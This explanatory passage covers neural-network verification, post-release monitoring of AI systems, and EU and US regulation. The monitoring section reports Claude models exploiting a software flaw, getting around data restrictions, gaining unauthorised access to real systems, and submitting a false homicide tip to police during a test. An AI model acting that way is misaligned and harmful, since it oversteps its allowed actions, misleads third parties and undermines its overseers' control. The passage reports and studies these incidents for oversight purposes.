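Neuron A adds the two inputs, neuron B adds them and subtracts 1, and the output is A minus twice B. Suppose the inputs can each differ from (1, 0) by up to 0.1, and the output must stay above 0.5. The sum of the inputs is then between 0.8 and 1.2, so A is in the same range and B is between 0 and 0.2. Combining the worst values gives a lower limit of 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is too low to prove that the output meets the requirement. But A and B can't take those values together, because both depend on the same sum.

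Two cases cover every input in the range. If the sum is 1 or less, B is 0 and the output equals the sum, which is at least 0.8. If the sum is more than 1, the output is 2 minus the sum, which is also at least 0.8. The requirement therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases a verification program may have to check. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Programs avoid checking most of them, but verification is still very hard in the worst case. In 2017, Guy Katz and others proved properties of networks with 300 neurons each, designed for a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. One property was that a network wouldn't report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed.

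Later programs have proved narrow properties of much larger networks, including VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million parameters. Randomised smoothing, which needs less computation, classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common answer. It can guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that no sufficiently small change to the image would alter the result. When Jeremy Cohen and others used it on ImageNet in 2019, the network classified 49% of test images correctly with a guarantee covering changes up to a particular size.

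Size is one difficulty, and defining what to prove is another. The aircraft property concerns distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has mathematically defined which pictures contain a pedestrian or which answers are helpful. Researchers can prove that small changes to a particular photograph don't alter its label, but this doesn't show that the label is right or that the same holds for other photographs. For a language model, it's more practical to verify the ordinary software around it, such as a program that blocks payments above a fixed limit.

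### Watching for failures after release

Monitoring can catch problems nobody predicted, if someone notices them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an automated assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive,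 but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when the company told them the following week. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

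Anthropic had the log from the start but didn't find the tip in it for more than two months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier investigation, which searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

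A person reading one transcript a minute would need more than 70 years of full-time work to read 9.2 million, so some of the review has to be automated. But then people have to rely on one opaque model to review another, and they need evidence that the reviewer is reliable too. One way to get it is to hide known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the reviewer finds. Finding 95 of 100 would be good evidence that it can detect incidents like those, but not that it can detect kinds nobody thought to plant.

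Monitoring also works better where failures are obvious. Car crashes leave damage, and US rules require robotaxi companies to report them. A false tip in a spam folder or a slightly wrong diagnosis may leave no sign that anything went wrong.

### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's tested accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that could make it unsafe. Information that helps to explain the output is required only "where applicable". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including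 measures against adversarial examples.

Neither article requires a developer to know what algorithm a network has learned. In that respect the law is closer to London's position than to Rudin's. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but the explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, not the network's internal workings.

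As originally adopted, the Act applied Articles 13 and 15 from 2 August 2026 to the uses mentioned above, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates may have changed since, and companies can check them in the current consolidated text. The two articles don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. Developers of general-purpose models, including language models, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. For the most powerful models, these duties include adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

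In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that include AI. The maker of a new high-risk device must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. But for most AI devices, the maker need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and usually does so without a randomised trial. This evidence is weaker than London's comparison with drugs suggests.

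In one case, US law regulates software less if its reasoning can be checked. Some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if, among other conditions, a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption, so a network that reads X-rays remains a device however well its maker explains it.

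Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, also lets the FDA approve a maker's plan for future changes to a device in advance. FDA guidance says the plan should describe the changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they might create. The maker can then retrain a network within those limits without a new application each time. After release, the maker generally has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused, counted from when it learns of the event. The deadline therefore doesn't speed up the discovery of failures that nobody has noticed.
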